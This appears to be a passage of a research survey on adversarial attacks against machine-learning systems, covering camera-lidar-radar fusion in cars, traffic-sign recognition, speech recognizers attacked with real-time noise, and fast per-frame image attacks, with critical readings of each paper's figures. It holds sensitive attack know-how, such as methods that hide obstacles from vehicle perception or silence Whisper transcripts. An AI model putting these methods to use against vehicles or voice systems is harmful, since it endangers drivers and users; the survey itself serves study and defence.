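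Using information from earlier frames gives a detector some protection. Cui and colleagues also tested BEVFormer, a camera-only detector that carries information forward from past images. The attack succeeded 85.6% of the time when the altered cone appeared in every frame, and 71.3% of the time when it appeared only in the current frame and earlier frames showed an ordinary cone. An object that works only from certain angles would lose some of its effect for the same reason.

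### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as a defence, but warned that an object's shape affects radar too. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, then attacked camera, lidar and radar together. In a test on a real vehicle, two small objects of the same type kept another vehicle hidden from the perception system, whereas the 2021 cone hid only itself.

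Adding a third sensor, such as radar, also helps only as much as the system uses it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five systems that combine camera and radar. Heavily blurring the camera image cut the accuracy of the two object detectors among them by about 25%, while radar distance errors of 200% cut it by 4% and 8%.

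The two disturbances have no common scale, so the percentages alone don't prove that radar is harder to attack. The researchers' explanation is that these detectors tend to find objects in the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match. False radar points are therefore nearly harmless, but radar can also do little to restore an object the camera has missed. Zhou and colleagues did not test attacks on both sensors at once.

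### Traffic signs and commercial cars

All these experiments used open-source or research systems. For cars on sale, the best evidence concerns a simpler task, recognizing traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs, made without access to the car's model, that consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, was the first large-scale measurement of published attacks on commercial sign recognition. Some attacks hide a real sign, and others make the system detect a false one. Existing attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not work on commercial systems in general. Overall success was much lower than the researchers had expected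 from earlier papers.

One likely major reason, according to the researchers, is a common design feature that they call spatial memorization. Once a system with this feature recognizes a sign at a location, it remembers the sign and doesn't need to recognize it again in every frame. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work in every frame until the car has passed.

Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 95% of frames, and the car records 20 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden for all 20 frames in only 36% of approaches. Under the same assumption, an attack that makes the car detect a false sign in just 5% of frames would succeed at least once in 64% of approaches, and the system might then keep that sign in memory. Requiring several matching frames before storing a sign would reduce this risk, but it would also make real signs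 easier to hide.

Consecutive frames are not independent in practice, because they show such similar views. Cao and colleagues' cone escaped detection at about 96% of positions. If frames were independent, it would stay hidden through 20 of them 44% of the time, but in their simulator it stayed hidden in every frame of every run. A per-frame success rate is therefore not enough to predict how the whole system will behave, which is why the commercial study introduced system-level measures of success.

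### Gates with several biometric checks

Some systems other than vehicles also compare several models. *Towards Multiple Black-boxes Attack via Adversarial Example Generation Network* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank door that opens only if a person's fingerprint, face and voice all match, so an attacker must pass all three checks.

The experiments did not include such a gate. Duan and colleagues attacked classifiers that judge photographs of faces, such as whether the person is male or wears glasses. One test used six classifiers, each for a different attribute, and another used three that all judged gender. The attack network had to make every classifier give the answer the attacker wanted.

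| Test | Range of individual success rates | All at once | All at once, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six attributes | 67–91% | 60.2% | 25% |
| Gender, three classifiers | 76–93% | 70.3% | 64% |

The six-attribute result is close to its ceiling of 67%, the rate on the most resistant classifier. Some faces were evidently easy to alter in ways that fooled all six classifiers, even though each classifier predicted a different attribute.

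However, the attack network has a separate output for each victim, so it can produce six altered versions of a photograph. The 60.2% probably counts photographs for which all six versions worked. Separate versions would suit a gate where each check has its own sensor, but not several models that examine the same image, because the attacker would need one version that fools them all. A fingerprint and a voice recording also have much less in common than two judgements about one face, so the checks at a real gate may fail together less often.

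Training against the six classifiers took 46 hours. The trained network then produced 300,000 altered images in 2.7 hours, or about 31 per second.

### Fooling some models and sparing others

An attacker may want one model to fail while another stays correct. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) describes a test of this with four classifiers and 25 images of class 0. For every image and each of the 15 possible groups of one or more classifiers, the researchers found a perturbation that made exactly that group classify the image as 9 while the others still classified it correctly.

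The two linear classifiers from the earlier worked example show why fooling one model while sparing another need not take a large change. Their gradients are (1, 2) and (2, −1), and each has a margin of 1. The change (ε, ε) fools the first at ε = 1/3 and lowers the second's margin only to 2/3, so the second stays correct. The change (ε/2, ε) leaves the second's margin unchanged and fools the first at ε = 0.4. Both values are below the 0.6 needed to fool both classifiers. Selective attacks rely on differences between models, unlike transfer, which relies on what they share. If the two classifiers had the same gradient and the same margin, an attacker could not fool one and spare the other.

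An attack that fools only some of the models would fail against a system that can be fooled only when every model is wrong, but it could be a good way to make the models disagree on purpose.

### When a cross-check helps

Whether an attacker needs all-at-once success depends on how the system combines its models and on what the attacker wants. For a car with two detectors, the possibilities are:

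| Rule | To hide a real obstacle | To create a false one | To make the car stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an obstacle if either detector sees one | Fool both | Fool one | Fool one |
| Report an obstacle only if both see one | Fool one | Fool both | Fool both |
| Stop if the detectors disagree | Fool both | Fool both | Fool one |

No rule for handling disagreement between the camera and lidar detectors forces the attacker to fool both in all three cases. Designers of a biometric gate have an easier choice because they can accept turning away some authorized people to keep intruders out, whereas a car that brakes every time its detectors disagree could be hit from behind.

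Disagreements between the camera and lidar also occur without any attack. Apollo's older lidar network missed the ordinary box in 15 of 99 frames. If the camera had seen the box every time, an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have gone off in about one frame in seven. Designers can set the alarm to go off only after a disagreement lasts several frames, but a car has little time to wait.

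Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right. In *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019), researchers computed adversarial examples on one model and gave them to 20 others. The 20 models disagreed on 51% of the examples. They all agreed on the other 49%, but comparing their answers can't show whether they were all right or had all made the same mistake. The attack wasn't designed to fool the 20 models together. A cross-check is most useful when the attacker can't compute a joint attack on the models and when the models tend to fail on different inputs, which some defenders now train them to do.

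## Attacking speech while it is being spoken

An attacker can prepare an altered traffic cone days before a car drives past it. Live speech is a streaming input, so the attacker can alter only words the speaker has not yet said, and must base the alteration on earlier sound even if computing it takes no time.

### The streaming constraint

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this restriction as a formula. Divide the input into n time steps, x(1) to x(n), and let d be the number of steps the attacker needs to process the data or play the noise. The perturbation at step t is

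r(t) = g( x(1), …, x(t − d − 1) ) if d + 1 < t ≤ n, and r(t) = 0 otherwise

where g is the attacker's method of computing it. Suppose a sentence lasts three seconds, each step is a tenth of a second, and the delay is half a second, so d is 5. The noise at step 20 can then depend only on steps 1 to 14, and the attacker can't alter the first six steps at all. Reducing d to zero would let the attacker use everything up to step 19, but still not step 20 itself.

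The attacker therefore faces a trade-off between hearing more of the sentence and altering more of it. Noise that starts with the first syllable can cover the whole sentence, but the attacker has to choose it before hearing what is said. An attacker who waits until the sentence is over knows which noise would have worked but can no longer use it.

Forecasting is possible because the parts of a stream depend on one another. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with inputs of two numbers that fall into two clusters. To fool the model, the attacker has to raise the second number in one cluster and lower it in the other. The attacker can tell the cluster from the first number, and so knows which way to push the second before it arrives. The same reasoning applies to other streams, such as market data.

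### Timing five bursts of noise

Gong and colleagues attacked a network that recognizes ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "go", in one-second recordings. Without an attack, it identified 88.7% of the commands correctly. They assumed that the attacker doesn't know the network's parameters but can query it without limit and see its confidence scores. They added five equally loud bursts of noise, each lasting 0.01 seconds, so the attacker only had to decide when to play them.

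They began with a slow attack that needs the complete recording. It keeps ten candidate sets of five starting times and recombines them over 75 rounds, favouring the sets that most reduce the recognizer's confidence in the correct word. This takes roughly 750 calls to the recognizer per command, far too many for live use.

The researchers ran the slow attack on thousands of recordings, then used imitation learning to train a second network to predict the attack's starting times from only the part of the command spoken so far. Learning by trial and error would have been harder, because the attacker finds out only at the end of a command whether the bursts worked. The trained network updates its five predictions every 0.01 seconds and plays a burst as soon as the predicted time has arrived or passed.

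The live attack changed the recognizer's answer in up to 43.5% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the slow attack. On recordings that were not in the recognizer's training data either, it reached 42.2%. The best result required bursts of noise at the highest amplitude the recordings allow. People could hear the noise even at low volume, though the researchers thought it would pass for ordinary loudspeaker interference. They added the noise to the recordings digitally and did not model how air and distance would weaken or distort it.

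The live attack makes two kinds of error that the slow one does not. Decision error occurs because the network has to act before its forecast is reliable. In one recording the researchers show in detail, it had played three of the five bursts by the time its estimates settled. Prediction error remains even after the network has heard the whole command. This is partly because the slow attack is hard to imitate, since it uses random numbers and can give different starting times for the same recording.

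On average, the live bursts were 0.1135 seconds away from the slow attack's times. When the network had the full command, its predictions were still 0.1091 seconds away. Gong and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the network's poor imitation of the slow attack, and that not knowing the future adds little. The timing figures support this, but they are an imperfect measure of success. The attack often worked even though the average error was about eleven times the length of a burst, so other starting times must work too.

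### Predicting the noise instead of the speech

In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) attacked recognizers that transcribe whole sentences rather than just ten commands. They wanted to protect conversations from eavesdropping devices without disturbing the people in the room. They considered it infeasible to predict the coming speech, so they trained a network to predict the attack noise directly.

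Noise that compromises between the possible next sounds can work better than noise designed for the most likely one. In a made-up example, the next sound is A with a probability of 60% and B with a probability of 40%. Noise designed for A causes an error 90% of the time if A comes and 10% of the time if B comes, which averages 58%. A compromise that causes an error 70% of the time in either case is better, even though it isn't the best noise for either sound.

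Training favours such compromises. Let s(t) be the speech up to time t, y(t) its correct transcript, f the recognizer and L its loss. The network g receives earlier speech and produces noise of length r after a delay δ. The researchers adjusted g to maximize

E[ L( f( s(t) + g( s(t − r − δ) ) ), y(t) ) ]

where E is the average over many recordings. All of this training takes place offline.

The network takes the last two seconds of speech as input and produces half a second of noise, which starts playing half a second later. Computing the noise takes 0.014 seconds, and the rest of the delay leaves time for recording and playback. The first two and a half seconds of speech are unprotected. The noise never exceeds 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude, and the researchers compare it to a quiet air conditioner.

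They measured success by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the recognizer inserts many words. The table gives word error rates on DeepSpeech, the recognizer used in training, with and without two defences, and on Wav2Vec2, a newer one that the network had not trained on. Both PGD attacks used gradients from the model under attack, so their results are white-box in every column.

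| Noise | DeepSpeech | With a denoiser | With adversarial training | Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 12.1% | 18.7% | 3.8% |
| White noise, same amplitude limit | 12.8% | 12.2% | 19.4% | 3.9% |
| White noise, limit 12.5 times as high | 47.1% | 12.2% | 19.3% | 70.3% |
| PGD on past speech, applied to later speech | 20.5% | 27.7% | 22.5% | 44.4% |
| Predicted noise | 80.2% | 47.0% | 52.5% | 28.0% |
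| PGD on the whole recording | 100.9% | 28.0% | 82.8% | 94.5% |

The delayed PGD attack is the best evidence that a real-time attack needs more than speed. PGD took more than three seconds to compute its noise, but the researchers ignored that time when they tested it. Even so, it raised the error on DeepSpeech only from 11.3% to 20.5%, because noise fitted to one stretch of speech has little effect on the next. PGD with access to the whole recording in advance raised the error to 100.9%.

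Chiquier and colleagues also tested how closely the predicted noise fits the speech. When they swapped the noise between speakers, the error on DeepSpeech fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. About two thirds of the increase in error over unaltered speech therefore depends on fitting the noise to the particular sentence. Playing the noise later than intended also weakened the attack, even after the researchers allowed for the shorter time the noise was active.

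The defences helped but did not restore normal accuracy. The researchers tested the denoiser against an adaptive attack, retraining the noise network with the denoiser in place. The paper is inconsistent about whether they also retrained the network for the adversarially trained recognizer. Adding a language model, which corrects unlikely word sequences, instead raised the error under attack to 87.6%, apparently because it split nonsense into extra real words.

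Human listeners made only 4% more transcription errors with the noise than without it. Short, common words such as "the" were the hardest to disrupt, and long words were the easiest. This suits a privacy tool because common words reveal little. The researchers also played the noise in real rooms but show only a few examples.

### Fast against one recognizer, weaker against others

On Wav2Vec2, the predicted noise raised the word error rate by 24 points, about a third of the increase on DeepSpeech, and the recognizer still transcribed most words correctly. The delayed PGD attack reached a word error rate of 44.4% on Wav2Vec2, so knowing the model helped more there than forecasting did, although PGD is too slow to use live.

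Computing time does not make this loss unavoidable. An attacker could train the noise network offline against several recognizers, as iwiwi's image attack network from the 2017 contest was trained against eight classifiers, and producing the noise would take no longer. But a single sound would then have to suit several recognizers and several possible continuations of the sentence, and each added demand probably makes it weaker against any one recognizer. Chiquier and colleagues trained against one recognizer at a time, so their results don't measure how much weaker it would be.

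In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a noise generator against Wav2Vec2 and tested whether the attack transferred to two other recognizers. At its strongest setting, the noise raised the word error rate on Wav2Vec2 from 2% to 35.6%. It raised the rate to 19.1% on HuBERT, which has a similar design, but the rate on Whisper-small stayed within one percentage point of its usual 4%.

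Whisper, made by OpenAI, differs from the other two in several ways that could explain this. It processes 30 seconds of sound together, so it can use clear speech on both sides of a disturbed stretch. It also chooses each word using the words before it, and it converts sound into a different form before analysing it. A universal perturbation and a generator trained against HuBERT also failed on Whisper. Xie and colleagues suggest adding a recognizer like Whisper to the training but did not try it.

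### Forecasting the words with a language model

Xie and colleagues also revisited predicting the speech. Their attack, Semantic Gambit, transcribes what the speaker has said so far and uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to continue the text. The generator receives the sound and the text and produces three seconds of noise with a hundredth of the speech's energy.

They compared it with the same generator without text, a universal perturbation, and their reconstruction of the 2021 method. The table shows each method's average word error rate on Wav2Vec2 over four tests, in which the attacker first listened for one, two, three or four seconds. The delay is the time between the end of listening and the start of the noise.

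| Attack | No delay | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Same generator, sound only | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Reconstruction of the 2021 method | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |

The headline result of 35.6% comes from the first column, which assumes that the attack takes no time. Xie and colleagues measured 0.56 to 0.73 seconds for the full computation, nearly all of it spent on the language model. They describe this as about five times faster than real time because it yields three seconds of noise, but that figure measures throughput, not the delay that matters here.

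On the hardware used, Semantic Gambit is realistic only with a one-second delay, at which it scored 17.0%. The sound-only generator needs a few thousandths of a second, so it could easily meet a half-second delay, at which it scored 17.1%. The language model therefore offers no practical advantage yet. A faster one would help, but its gain over sound alone at half a second was only about two points.

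It is also doubtful that the attack works by anticipating words. When the researchers replaced the language model's guesses with the recognizer's own transcript of the coming speech, the average error at zero delay fell from 27.9% to 17.9%. They conclude that the text helps even if it doesn't match what the speaker says. The results rise and fall irregularly as the delay grows, which suggests that some of the differences come from chance in training.

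The reconstruction did much worse on Wav2Vec2 than the original method's 28.0%, although it had trained on that recognizer. The two figures are not comparable, because Xie and colleagues disturbed only three seconds of each recording but counted errors over the whole recording. They also did not play any audio over the air or test a commercial service.

### Sounds that need no forecast

An attacker who uses a universal perturbation does not need to forecast the speech. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes AdvPulse, an attack that uses fixed sounds lasting less than a second. They work at any point during the speech, so the attacker does not have to synchronize them with the speaker. Its developers demonstrated it only on models that identify a speaker or choose from a list of commands, which have far fewer possible outputs than a recognizer that transcribes open speech.

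A comparable sound for Whisper is fixed, lasts 0.64 seconds and is played before someone speaks. It imitates the internal marker that ends a transcript, so Whisper writes nothing. *GhostPrefix* reports that this earlier attack succeeds more than 97% of the time and works across datasets and tasks. For smaller versions of Whisper, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports settings that make such a sound less audible while keeping most of its effect.

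This makes Whisper's resistance to Semantic Gambit look less reassuring. The noise from Wav2Vec2 failed on Whisper, but a sound designed around one of Whisper's own features succeeded without any live computation. However, that sound is unlikely to work on recognizers that lack the feature. Also, as Chiquier and colleagues point out, anyone who knows a fixed sound can subtract it from the recording. Adaptive noise does not have this weakness.

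### Hiding a conversation from eavesdroppers

The same techniques can sabotage a voice assistant or protect a private conversation. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AudioShield, a privacy tool for calls that runs on the speaker's device, between the microphone and the calling software. The streaming constraint no longer applies because AudioShield can alter the speech before sending it on. The other person hears everything slightly later.

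AudioShield uses a universal perturbation, but doesn't add it to the sound itself. An encoder E turns the speech x into a set of numbers, the tool adds a fixed perturbation δ to them, and a decoder D turns the result back into sound:

x′ = D( E(x) + δ )

The researchers computed δ using only one surrogate, DeepSpeech 2. They tested the tool on 2,000 short clips and counted a clip as protected if the recognizer got at least half its characters wrong.

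| Recognizer | Clips protected |
|---|---|
| Google | 91% |
| Amazon | 78% |
| iFlytek | 80% |
| Alibaba | 81% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 85% |
| Qwen-Audio (based on a language model) | 77% |
| MooER (based on a language model) | 80% |

These transfer results, which include commercial services, are far better than those of the live noise attacks, partly because AudioShield changes the speech much more. On an automatic quality measure from 1 to 5, the altered clips scored 2.45 and unaltered speech scored about 4. Human listeners rated the sound of the altered clips 2.91 out of 5, which doesn't establish how easily they could follow the words.

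An eavesdropper could run several recognizers and keep whichever transcript makes sense, so the speaker needs the same audio to fool all of them. Jin and colleagues report only a separate success rate for each of four commercial services. If all four had transcribed the same clips, those rates would imply that between 29% and 78% of the clips fooled every service. The true limits may differ slightly because the researchers left out clips for which a service returned no text.

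In a live test, a loudspeaker played ten clips to a laptop half a metre away, and AudioShield altered them with a delay of 0.41 seconds. It protected eight of the ten clips against Google and nine against each of the other three services, so between five and eight clips fooled all four. When the researchers sent altered speech through a Zoom call, the average protection rate was 80%. Ten clips are too few for a precise estimate, but the test covered the whole path from live sound to a commercial transcript, and none of the noise attacks above was tested that way.

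An attacker who disrupts a voice command needs to succeed only once, at that moment. A person hiding a conversation has to choose the noise first, and the eavesdropper can then keep the recording and try new denoisers or better recognizers for years. Chiquier and colleagues trained their noise for the same denoiser they tested it against, so the 47.0% error may overstate the protection against an eavesdropper who picks a denoiser afterwards. They warn users not to rely too heavily on the method, and note that they trained it on Western speech and did not test it on other languages or on people with speech impediments.

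An attacker could hide a phone near a voice-controlled device and interfere with commands as the owner speaks them. Earlier attacks had to replay a prepared recording, which the owner might notice. Xie and colleagues worry most about people who depend on spoken interfaces, because they may be less able to check what the recognizer understood.

### Models that decide continuously

A command recognizer gives one answer at the end of the recording, but some other models give a new answer at every step. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe, Shin and Hamm, 2022) extended live attacks to such models, including one that steers a car from camera images and one that estimates a hospital patient's risk of death every hour. These models are recurrent, meaning they update an internal memory with each input, so changing one input can also affect later answers.

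At each step t, the attack chooses the change that minimizes

L(t) + E[ L(t + 1) + … + L(t + K) ]

where L(i) measures how far the model's answer at step i is from the one the attacker wants, and K is the number of steps the attack looks ahead. A second network supplies the expected future inputs. Looking further ahead helps only as long as those predictions are reasonably accurate.

Across six datasets, the attack performed on average 98% as well as an ideal attack that sees the real future, and 138% as well as a greedy attack that considers only the current step. It kept 93% of its performance when its predictions were replaced with randomly chosen past inputs. Most of the gain therefore comes from planning for the model's memory, and accurate forecasts add comparatively little.

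Joe and colleagues assume white-box access and an attacker who can see each input before altering it, for example by intercepting it between the sensor and the model. Under the streaming constraint of Gong and colleagues, the attacker has to choose the noise before the speaker makes the sound it will cover. The work of Joe and colleagues therefore does not show that forecasting is nearly solved for speech.

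An attack that uses the current input must also compute its change before the next input arrives. The attack needed 0.03 seconds per step to reach 90% of its full effect on the hospital data, where steps are an hour apart. On the steering task it needed 0.25 seconds, but a new camera frame arrives about every 0.03 seconds. It would have to run about eight times faster to keep up, for instance by starting from the previous frame's perturbation instead of from scratch.

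## Attacking camera frames as they arrive

A camera that records 25 frames a second gives an attacker 40 milliseconds for each one. If the attacker can intercept each frame on its way to the model, computing the attack in time is a bigger problem than predicting what the frame will show.

Attackers can reduce computing time during an attack in three ways. They can add one fixed pattern to every frame, train a network beforehand to turn each frame into a perturbation in one pass, or store a pattern and refine it for each frame. Only refinement needs a model's gradients during the attack.

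### One pattern for every frame

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed fixed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They started with an empty pattern and added it to one photograph after another. Whenever the classifier still gave a photograph its original label, they computed the smallest further change that would alter the label and added it to the pattern. If any pixel in the pattern then exceeded the limit ε, they brought it back to that limit. They went through the photographs several times, until the pattern changed a large enough share of the labels.

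They then tested the patterns on 50,000 new photographs, with ε at 10/255. The table shows how often each pattern changed the label.

| Network the pattern was made for | On that network | On the five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |

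A changed label can be correct, because the networks had mislabelled some photographs before the attack. The rates are still high for an attack that needs no online computation, and well above the 59% that Wang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 when only ten pictures shared a perturbation. ImageNet classifiers choose among a thousand labels, many of them similar, which probably makes a label easier to change.

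The VGG-16 pattern transferred best on average. It could have changed the label on all six networks at once for at most 55.8% of photographs, and the rates on the individual networks are too low to guarantee that it did so for any.

Defenders can't simply subtract a known pattern, because an attacker can produce a different one by going through the photographs in a different order. Retraining helps only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on photographs altered with ten such patterns, but a new pattern computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels.

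### Networks that output an attack in one pass

The fast contest entry by iwiwi used a trained attack network. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, had described such networks earlier that year. They trained a network g to minimize

β · L₂( g(x), x ) + L₂( f(g(x)), r )

where L₂ measures the distance between its two arguments, f gives the victim's class probabilities, and r is the output the attacker wants. The first term keeps the altered picture close to the original, and β sets how much that matters.

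To get r, the researchers changed the victim's normal output as little as possible. Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.6 for "3", 0.3 for "8" and 0.1 for "7", and the target is "7". They replace the 0.1 with 0.9, which is 1.5 times the highest probability, and rescale the numbers to add up to 1. The probabilities become 0.33 for "3", 0.17 for "8" and 0.5 for "7", so the target ranks first and the correct answer second.

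An attack network trained against one digit classifier made it output the target label on 82.5% of digits. The rate was only 8% to 29% on four other classifiers, one of which had the same architecture as the first. Training against three classifiers together raised the rates on the two left out to 35% and 64%. The rates on the three used in training were 83% to 94%, so between 64% and 83% of the digits fooled all three. Some of the gain may come from larger changes to the digits, since three terms in the objective now rewarded fooling a classifier and only one rewarded similarity to the original digit.

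Baluja and Fischer also attacked a large ImageNet classifier with two kinds of network. Networks that redrew the whole photograph produced the target label 57% to 92% of the time. Networks that only output a perturbation to add to the photograph succeeded 43% to 86% of the time for three of the four target labels, but almost never produced the fourth, "volcano". The perturbation networks output nearly the same pattern for every photograph, so an attacker could store that pattern and use it without running the network.

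Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network that learns to tell altered pictures from real ones. The attack network, AdvGAN, has to fool both this network and the victim model, so its pictures look more natural. AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an iterated attack.

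FGSM's 0.06 seconds already amounts to more than 16,000 pictures a second, so a live attacker would gain little from AdvGAN's extra speed on small pictures. A better reason to use AdvGAN is that its attacks are stronger. When Xiao and colleagues made attacks for undefended networks and tried them on adversarially trained versions, AdvGAN beat FGSM in 14 of 15 comparisons, though its success rates were only 6% to 29%.

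An attack network can also work without white-box access if the attacker can query the victim beforehand. Xiao and colleagues first trained a surrogate on the victim's outputs for unaltered pictures, and the resulting attack fooled two CIFAR-10 networks on only 10% and 13% of pictures. They then alternated between training the attack network against the surrogate and retraining the surrogate on the victim's outputs for the altered pictures. This raised the rates to 79% and 82%.

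### ROOM: a stored pattern refined for each frame

Guesmi and colleagues wanted an attack that fits the individual picture, as PGD does, but starts closer to success. Their method, ROOM, begins offline with a source class and a target class, such as "cat" and "dog". The attacker runs an ordinary targeted attack on m pictures of the source class, which gives m perturbations P₁ to Pₘ. Each perturbation gets a score equal to the sum of its correlations with the others:

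Sᵢ = Σₖ corr(Pᵢ, Pₖ), for all k other than i

The attacker keeps the perturbation with the highest score. Suppose there are three perturbations, A, B and C, with correlations of 0.6 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C. The scores are 1.1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C, so the attacker stores A. The stored pattern is a real perturbation from one picture, not an average.

This works because perturbations that turn the same class into the same other class resemble each other. In all three image datasets that Guesmi and colleagues tested, perturbations for the same pair of classes correlated more strongly than perturbations for different pairs. The choice of pattern also made a large difference. On handwritten digits with a perturbation size of 0.2, the classifier's accuracy was below 20% with the highest-scoring pattern and as high as 90% with the lowest-scoring one.

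When a picture arrives, the attacker starts PGD from the stored pattern instead of from zero or random noise, and stops when the time is up.

Because each pattern is for one pair of classes, the attacker has to know what a frame shows before choosing a pattern. Even with a fixed target, a classifier with a thousand classes would require 999 patterns. Classifying the frame first would also take some of the online time.

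### How much time the pattern saves

Guesmi and colleagues compared the speeds at which ROOM and ordinary PGD reached 60% success:

| Pictures | ε | ROOM, frames per second | Ordinary PGD, frames per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 200 | 1.4 | 143 |
| ImageNet | 0.025 | 16 | 0.625 | 26 |

The researchers report a speed-up of up to 90 times in the paper's summary, but elsewhere they report up to 12 times over PGD and 5 times over another iterated attack, by Carlini and Wagner. These figures are inconsistent with each other and with the ratios in the table.

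The results for a fixed number of PGD steps are a better guide because they don't depend on the hardware or the timing method. The table gives success rates at ε = 0.3 for digits and ε = 0.03 for the other images.

| Pictures | PGD steps | Random start | Start from ROOM's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 | 10.5% | 52.3% |
| Digits | 10 | 53.0% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 37.9% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 67.7% | 73.5% |
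| ImageNet | 1 | 28.1% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 71.9% | 79.1% |

On digits, ROOM achieved in five steps about what a random start achieved in ten. On CIFAR-10, both passed 60% by the second step. A step takes equally long from either starting point, so these results suggest a speed-up of about two at most, far below 143. Another of the researchers' tests directly contradicts that figure. With the same ε, ordinary PGD from a random start fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 79% of pictures at 12 frames a second, although it supposedly could not reach 60% above 1.4 frames a second. ROOM gives PGD a useful starting point, but the large speed-ups are not credible without a replication.

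The fastest result, on digits, has a similar problem. Guesmi and colleagues report 100% success at 1,250 frames a second, or 0.8 milliseconds per picture, with ε at 0.25, but ROOM reached only 93.2% in a separate test with 40 milliseconds and a larger ε of 0.3. The first test covered only four pairs of digits, which may have been easy.

ROOM also probably couldn't keep up with a camera. It processes 16 ImageNet pictures a second, or one every 62.5 milliseconds, while a camera running at 25 frames a second allows only 40 milliseconds. The researchers say ROOM can match such a camera, with up to 85% success at a larger ε of 0.035 and 30 milliseconds per picture, or about 33 frames a second. They don't name the dataset for this result.

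ROOM steers each picture towards a target class, but the researchers counted any wrong label as a success, so the success rates don't measure how often an attacker would get the label they wanted. The tests also assumed white-box access and digital pictures. The models were small or old, and the measured times don't include the time needed to intercept a frame and deliver the altered version.

The processor was a Tesla K80, the model used in the 2017 contest. Newer processors are much faster, while cameras still record at similar rates, so a few steps of ordinary PGD against a network of this size could probably now run in 40 milliseconds. Larger victim models would offset some of that speedup. On video, the previous frame's perturbation would often be a better starting point than a pattern made from other pictures.

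Guesmi and colleagues also compared ROOM with YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), a method designed for fast adversarial training. YOPO runs most of its updates through the network's first layer alone and makes one full pass per group of updates. Since YOPO reduces the computation per step and ROOM improves the starting point, an attacker can use both. All attacks in the table had the same time per picture.

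| Attack | Digits, 40 ms, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 80 ms, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, random start | 82.4% | 79% |
| YOPO, random start | 84.0% | 83% |
| PGD, ROOM's pattern | 93.2% | 88% |
| YOPO, ROOM's pattern | 96.3% | 92% |

The better starting point helped more than the steps that needed less computation. The combination did best here, but on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.02 it reached 84%, compared with 85% for ROOM with ordinary PGD.

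### Choosing which items to attack

Altering every frame gives a defender many chances to notice. In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who may alter only k of the n items in a stream. The attacker must decide whether to alter each item as it arrives and can't return to one that has passed.

This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must hire or reject each on the spot. A common strategy is to let the first part of the stream pass and use it to learn what a good item looks like. The researchers' algorithm, VIRTUAL+, lists the k highest values in this first part. Afterwards it selects any item whose value is at least the lowest on the list, replaces that lowest value with the new one, and stops after k selections.

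Suppose k is 2, the values are 5, 9, 4, 7, 6, 8, 3 and 10, and the attacker only watches the first four. The list then holds 9 and 7. The attacker skips 6 and attacks 8, which replaces 7 on the list, then skips 3 and attacks 10. The attacked values total 18, while an attacker who knew the whole stream would have chosen 10 and 9, which total 19. An older algorithm, VIRTUAL, would have skipped the 10 because it replaces 8, and VIRTUAL attacks only when the value being replaced comes from the watching phase.

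Mladenovic and colleagues proved that, for long streams in random order, VIRTUAL+ obtains on average at least 42.7% of the best possible total when k is 2, and at least 47.7% when k is 4. These guarantees assume that the attacker knows each item's true value. In the experiments, the attacker instead used a surrogate model's loss on the item after attacking it. The table gives the share of 1,000 chosen pictures that fooled the victim.

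| Victim | Attack | Chosen at random | Chosen by VIRTUAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks | FGSM | 65.0% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet networks | PGD | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| Digit classifiers | FGSM | 45.7% | 82.9% |
| Digit classifiers | PGD | 67.9% | 49.7% |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | FGSM | 32.5% | 91.7% |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | PGD | 38.7% | 94.2% |

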